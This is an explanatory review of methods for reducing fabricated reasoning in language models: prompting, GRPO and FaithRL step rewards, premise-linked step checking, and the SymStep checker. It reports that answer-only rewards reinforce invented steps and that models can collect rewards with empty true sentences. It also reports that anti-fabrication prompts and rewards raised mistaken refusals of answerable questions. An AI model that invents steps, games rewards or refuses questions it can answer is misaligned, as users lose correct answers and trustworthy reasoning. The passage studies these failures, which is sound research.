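A simple way to reduce fabrication is to tell the model not to make things up. Developers can also train models to stick to the premises, or check each step that a model writes. All of these methods leave the reasoning to the model, unlike the remedies that use a prover for deduction, run the model's code or return an ontology reasoner's answer. Most of these prompts, training methods and checks target fabrication, and some reduce it but cause more omissions.

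### Telling a model not to make things up

*Not All Needles Are Found* measures the benefits and drawbacks of this instruction in long documents. The researchers took Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, which runs to about two million tokens, and shortened it to fit each model's limit. They inserted made-up facts about the characters and asked 30 questions, which covered stated facts, conclusions that follow from the facts, and information that the text does not contain.

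The standard prompt asked for the most logical answer that the text supports. The other prompt also told the model to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the text neither stated nor implied the answer, and included the words "Don't make it up." Each model took 100 quizzes with each prompt, covering ten document lengths and ten positions for the facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with the added instructions.

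| Model | Longest document (tokens) | Stated facts | Inferences | Nothing invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 98.4 → 98.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 | 86.5 → 87.0 |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 272,000 | 96.4 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 92.1 | 74.1 → 89.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 78.7 → 78.8 | 58.5 → 58.0 | 83.2 → 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 99.4 → 98.7 | 93.6 → 94.0 | 86.7 → 91.2 |

ChatGPT-5-mini accounted for nearly all of the lost answers. For every 100 questions of each kind, the instruction prevented about 16 invented answers but also suppressed about six stated facts and four inferences. In documents of the maximum length, it prevented 17 invented answers and suppressed 17 stated facts and 20 inferences. The instruction allowed implied answers, so a model that followed it properly would still have made those inferences.

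The instruction led DeepSeek-V3.2 to invent a third fewer answers with almost no increase in omissions, so the trade-off between the two failures is not inevitable. It had almost no effect on Gemini or Claude.

The two prompts also differ in whether they offer "not mentioned" as an answer. The standard prompt did not, so some models may have invented answers because they had no explicit way to decline. Adding only this option, without the prohibition, might prevent many of the invented answers and lose fewer correct ones.

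In a second experiment, the researchers scattered ten facts through maximum-length documents in nine different patterns. When the facts followed a bell curve around the middle, ChatGPT-5-mini answered 60% of both the fact questions and the inference questions with the standard prompt. With the instruction, it answered none of them, while its score for avoiding inventions rose from 80% to 100%. A program that always replied "not mentioned" would get the same scores, so a low fabrication rate means little unless omission is also measured.

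The researchers attribute some of these failures to dispersed facts. Claude's results fit that explanation. At full length, it found 68% of the facts when they were all in one paragraph but only 30% when they were spread evenly. ChatGPT-5-mini's results do not fit, because with the standard prompt it found all ten facts when they were spread evenly but none when they were clustered tightly around the middle. However, each pattern had only one quiz per prompt, so a single bad response could account for all ten misses.

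### How a reward for the answer reinforces invented steps

Reinforcement learning often rewards a model only for its final answer. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several responses to the same question, and each response receives an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes every token in a response with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in a response with a negative advantage less likely.

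Suppose a model answers the question about Alice and the payroll system four times. One response proves from the policy that she may open it. Another overlooks her confirmed identity, invents a manager who vouched for her, and also answers yes. The other two overlook her confirmed identity and answer that her permission can't be proved. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The response that invents a manager gets the same advantage as the valid proof. The last two responses correctly state that Alice is trained, but their negative advantages make the model less likely to state this.

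In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. As GRPO training continued, the model's answers became more faithful to the supplied text, but its reasoning traces became less faithful.

To test whether unsupported steps do harm, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on such steps from traces that had ended in correct answers. The 1.5B model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of these questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 49%. These rates are higher than ordinary use would produce, because the researchers told GPT-5.2 to write misleading questions and kept whichever of five candidates caused the most errors.

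### Rewards for individual steps

Two methods from 2026, both named FaithRL, reward steps as well as answers. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, begin with a strict ideal, in which a trace uses exactly the evidence that the question needs. This would exclude omissions as well as fabrications. The reward they train with is looser. Its first part depends on the answer:

```
+y0   right answer, or "I don't know" if the evidence is insufficient
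 0    "I don't know" if the evidence is sufficient
-x0   wrong answer
```

Here x0 is the share of questions the model answered correctly before training, and y0 is the share it answered wrongly. When the evidence is known to be sufficient, answering increases the average reward only if the model's chance of being right exceeds x0 ÷ (x0 + y0). Based on the untrained models' scores on MuSiQue-Full, the training question set, this threshold is 62% for Llama 3.1 8B and 78% for Qwen2.5-7B. If the reward were simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, any chance above zero would be enough.

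For the second part, a larger model checks whether the needed evidence supports each sentence of the trace. The response's advantage is then multiplied by a weight for each sentence:

| Response's advantage | Supported sentence | Unsupported sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | α |
| Zero or negative | α | 1 |

The best results came with α = 0, where an invented sentence in a good response gets no reward and a supported sentence in a bad response gets no penalty.

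Nie and colleagues go further and penalise invented sentences even when the answer is right. A classifier judges whether the supplied text supports each sentence, which then receives this reward:

```
answer wrong:                          -1
answer right, sentence unsupported:    -1
answer right, sentence supported:      max(0, 1 - 0.2 L) - repetition penalty
```

The deduction L counts how often the trace has returned to the same earlier sentence. Without it, a model can collect rewards by writing true sentences that add nothing. When the classifier finds an unsupported sentence, the method also cuts the response just before that sentence and has the model write a new continuation. The two versions are identical up to the cut, so any difference in their rewards applies only to the text after it.

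The next table compares the training signals when a group contains both right and wrong answers. A plus sign means training makes the sentence more likely.

| Sentence | Answer-only GRPO | Gui and colleagues (α = 0) | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, answer right | + | + | + |
| Invented, answer right | + | 0 | − |
| Supported, answer wrong | − | 0 | − |
| Invented, answer wrong | − | − | − |

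Neither method has a term for a needed premise that the trace never uses. The omission is not penalised if the answer is still right. If the answer is wrong, Nie and colleagues' reward penalises the whole trace equally, so the penalty does not identify the missing premise.

Gui and colleagues' weights can remove even this penalty from the steps. They assume in their mathematical argument that a trace made of supported steps has covered the evidence, but their check establishes only that each sentence has support. Suppose a model states that Alice is trained and must also be verified, and then gives up. Both statements are supported, so neither is penalised. If the model also claimed that no premise confirms her identity, that sentence would probably fail the check and take the full penalty. The method therefore penalises an omission more when the model says that the premise is missing.

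### What step rewards did to refusals

Gui and colleagues tested their models on questions that need facts from several documents, including some with part of the evidence missing. The table gives results for MuSiQue-Full. The "I don't know" share is what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers.

| Model and training | Evidence sufficient: right | wrong | "I don't know" | Evidence insufficient: answered anyway |
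|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 41.6% | 32.3% | 26.1% | 33.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 68.9% | 16.7% | 14.4% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FaithRL | 65.3% | 12.4% | 22.3% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 31.2% | 19.7% | 49.1% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 65.9% | 23.5% | 10.6% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FaithRL | 54.2% | 9.1% | 36.7% | 2.8% |

FaithRL reduced both wrong answers and mistaken refusals compared with the untrained models. Compared with GRPO, it led to fewer wrong answers but more mistaken refusals. On questions with sufficient evidence, Qwen's wrong answers fell by 14 percentage points, while its mistaken refusals rose by 26. This difference is not visible in the averages over all three test sets, where 82.4% of responses were right with FaithRL and 82.8% with GRPO.

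The lenient reward for "I don't know" is only one cause of unnecessary refusals. When Gui and colleagues combined the sentence weights with the ordinary reward of 1 or 0, Qwen still refused 38.1% of the questions that had sufficient evidence. We would expect this if training does not penalize supported steps that stop too early, though the experiment does not test that explanation.

Gui and colleagues' test of their own assumptions gives more direct evidence on omission. Across all of MuSiQue-Full, the share of Qwen's responses that used all the needed evidence rose from 26% before training to 39% after, but the share in which every step was supported fell from 36% to 26%. This drop is hard to reconcile with their other finding, that the proportion of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training. Part of that rise may reflect fewer irrelevant sentences rather than fewer invented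 ones, because the measure also counts a true but irrelevant sentence as unsupported.

Nie and colleagues tested three small reasoning models on five sets of questions about supplied texts. They measured faithfulness as the share of final answers that a model judge rated as supported by the text, and accuracy as an F1 score for overlap with the reference answer.

| Model | Untrained: faithfulness | accuracy | GRPO: faithfulness | accuracy | Step rewards: faithfulness | accuracy |
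|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 | 44.9 | 77.3 | 38.7 | 79.8 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 | 60.2 | 80.0 | 63.7 | 83.5 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 | 69.3 | 81.8 | 69.9 | 91.5 | 73.7 |

On news articles, the share of unsupported sentences in the DeepSeek model's traces also fell, from 21.0% to 7.5% when the answer was right and from 40.6% to 13.9% when it was wrong. Accuracy rose for every model, so there is no sign that reducing fabrication increased omission. The reward does little to encourage refusal, since it scores a mistaken refusal the same as a wrong answer.

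Most of the gain in faithfulness seems to come from rewriting traces after an unsupported sentence. Without the rewriting, the DeepSeek model's faithfulness was 67.2, below the 77.3 it reached with GRPO, although its accuracy was still higher at 54.3.

### Checking a step against what it depends on

A finished trace can be checked without training the model that wrote it. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) first link each step to the earlier steps it depends on. The linked steps are together enough for a reader to verify the step, and removing any one of them would make it unverifiable. A model then judges the step while seeing only the steps linked to it, which keeps irrelevant material from distracting it.

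The method also separates new mistakes from inherited ones. A program follows the links between steps and marks any valid step that depends on a faulty one as an "accumulation error". In the argument that Bob may open payroll, the claim that he confirmed his identity is a new mistake, and everything derived from it is an accumulation error.

The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B's solutions to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o had inserted errors into some of the solutions. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. In a manual check of 71 samples, the researchers disagreed with its links in four and its error labels in five. The table shows how well GPT-4o found the links and how often it then judged steps correctly.

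| Dataset | Links: precision | recall | All steps: whole solution in view | only linked steps | Steps of correct solutions: whole solution in view | only linked steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.9% | 94.4% | 68.5% | 79.8% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| MATH | 69.4% | 89.8% | 66.5% | 76.5% | 98.6% | 91.8% |
| Orca-Math | 71.1% | 92.2% | 68.6% | 73.0% | 100% | 93.1% |
| MetaMathQA | 75.5% | 90.4% | 69.4% | 79.4% | 99.3% | 89.9% |

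Recall matters more than precision here because a missing link can make a sound step look unsupported, while an extra one only adds reading. Accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points on all four datasets. The largest change was for accumulation errors. In the incorrect GSM8K solutions, GPT-4o recognised 13.2% of these errors when it saw the whole solution and 44.9% when it saw only the linked steps.

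But false alarms rose on three of the four datasets. On MATH, GPT-4o misjudged about 8% of the steps in correct solutions, up from 1.4%. If these mistakes were independent, a correct solution of ten steps would pass without a false alarm 43% of the time, compared with 87% before. A model told to delete every flagged step would remove sound steps along with faulty ones.

### What a check of written steps can miss

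The second of the four responses about Alice shows the limits of this kind of check. Written out, its argument is:

| Step | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice is trained. | F1 | Pass |
| 2. Alice's manager vouched for her. | None | Fail |
| 3. A manager's word counts as verification. | None | Fail |
| 4. Alice is verified. | Steps 2 and 3 | Valid, but rests on failed steps |
| 5. Alice may open payroll. | R1, steps 1 and 4 | Valid, but rests on a failed step |

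The check catches both inventions. Suppose the model then removes everything that failed or depended on a failure, and writes this instead:

| Step | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice is trained. | F1 | Pass |
| 2. Alice may open payroll if she is verified. | R1, step 1 | Pass |

The revised version concludes that nobody can show that Alice may open payroll. Every written step now passes, but the answer has changed from right to wrong. Premise precision has risen from 2/4 to 2/2, while premise recall is still 2/4, because neither version uses the confirmation of Alice's identity (F2) or the rule that makes it count as verification (R2).

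Checking every step in the trace is enough to confirm an answer of "provable", but not an answer of "not provable", because the trace may have left out a premise needed for a proof. To check the second answer, someone has to search the whole policy for a way to show that Alice is verified, as Prolog does.

Showing the checker only the linked steps could make an omission harder to catch. If the model wrote that no premise confirms Alice's identity, a checker with the full policy could find F2 and reject the claim. A checker that saw only linked material would miss F2, because the model did not use it and so would not have linked it to the step.

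### Checking claims with a program

*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a small program instead of a language model to check claims. Its main test is grid puzzles similar to the Zebra puzzles. The model makes one claim at a time, such as that Alice has the cat. The program keeps a list of the values still possible for each person and attribute. When it accepts the claim about the cat, it removes the cat from everyone else's list and fills in any value that is now the only one left. It rejects a claim if the value is no longer possible or if accepting it would leave someone with no possible value.

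The program checks each new claim against the claims it has already accepted, not against the clues. In one puzzle, Alice has the cat, Bob the dog and Carol the fish. If the model first claimed, wrongly, that Carol has the cat, the program as described would accept this and later reject the correct claim that Alice has it. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that an invented claim can pass if it is consistent with the earlier ones.

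A variant follows each accepted claim with a hint that names the undecided item with the fewest possible values and lists those values. The table shows Claude Haiku's scores.

| Problems | Trace only | Checks | Checks and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 grid puzzles | 0% | 86% | 100% |
| 35 puzzles from ZebraLogicBench | 0% | 80% | 97% |
| 6 scheduling puzzles | 0% | 83% | 67% |
| 15 law school admission problems | 87% | 100% | 100% |
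| 35 algebra problems | 89% | 66% | 89% |

The hints helped more than the checks. On six of the grid puzzles, each tried three times, Claude succeeded in every attempt with hints alone and in 72% of attempts with checks alone. It made no contradictory claims in the runs with hints, and its failures with checks alone came from repeating itself without making progress. These puzzles therefore hardly tested the part of the system aimed at fabrication. The hints address something closer to omission, because Claude already had the clues it needed and the hints showed where to apply them. On the scheduling puzzles the hints may have hurt, since the two that Claude solved only without hints had a natural order that the hints interrupted.

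The size of the improvement is doubtful. Usmanova and colleagues report that a bug in the program that read the answers affected Claude Sonnet's 0% scores without SymStep, and a similar bug may have affected Haiku. The smallest ZebraLogicBench puzzles have two houses and three attributes, which allows only eight arrangements, yet Haiku solved none of the nine, either with a trace or when answering directly.

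The hints may also have contained more than the list of open possibilities. In an abridged sample run, one hint lists the cat as Alice's only possible pet before the model has made any claim about pets. The program could not have derived this from the claims shown, so either the sample leaves out some claims or the program had information from the clues. If it had that information, Claude's perfect score with hints partly reflects deductions the program made.
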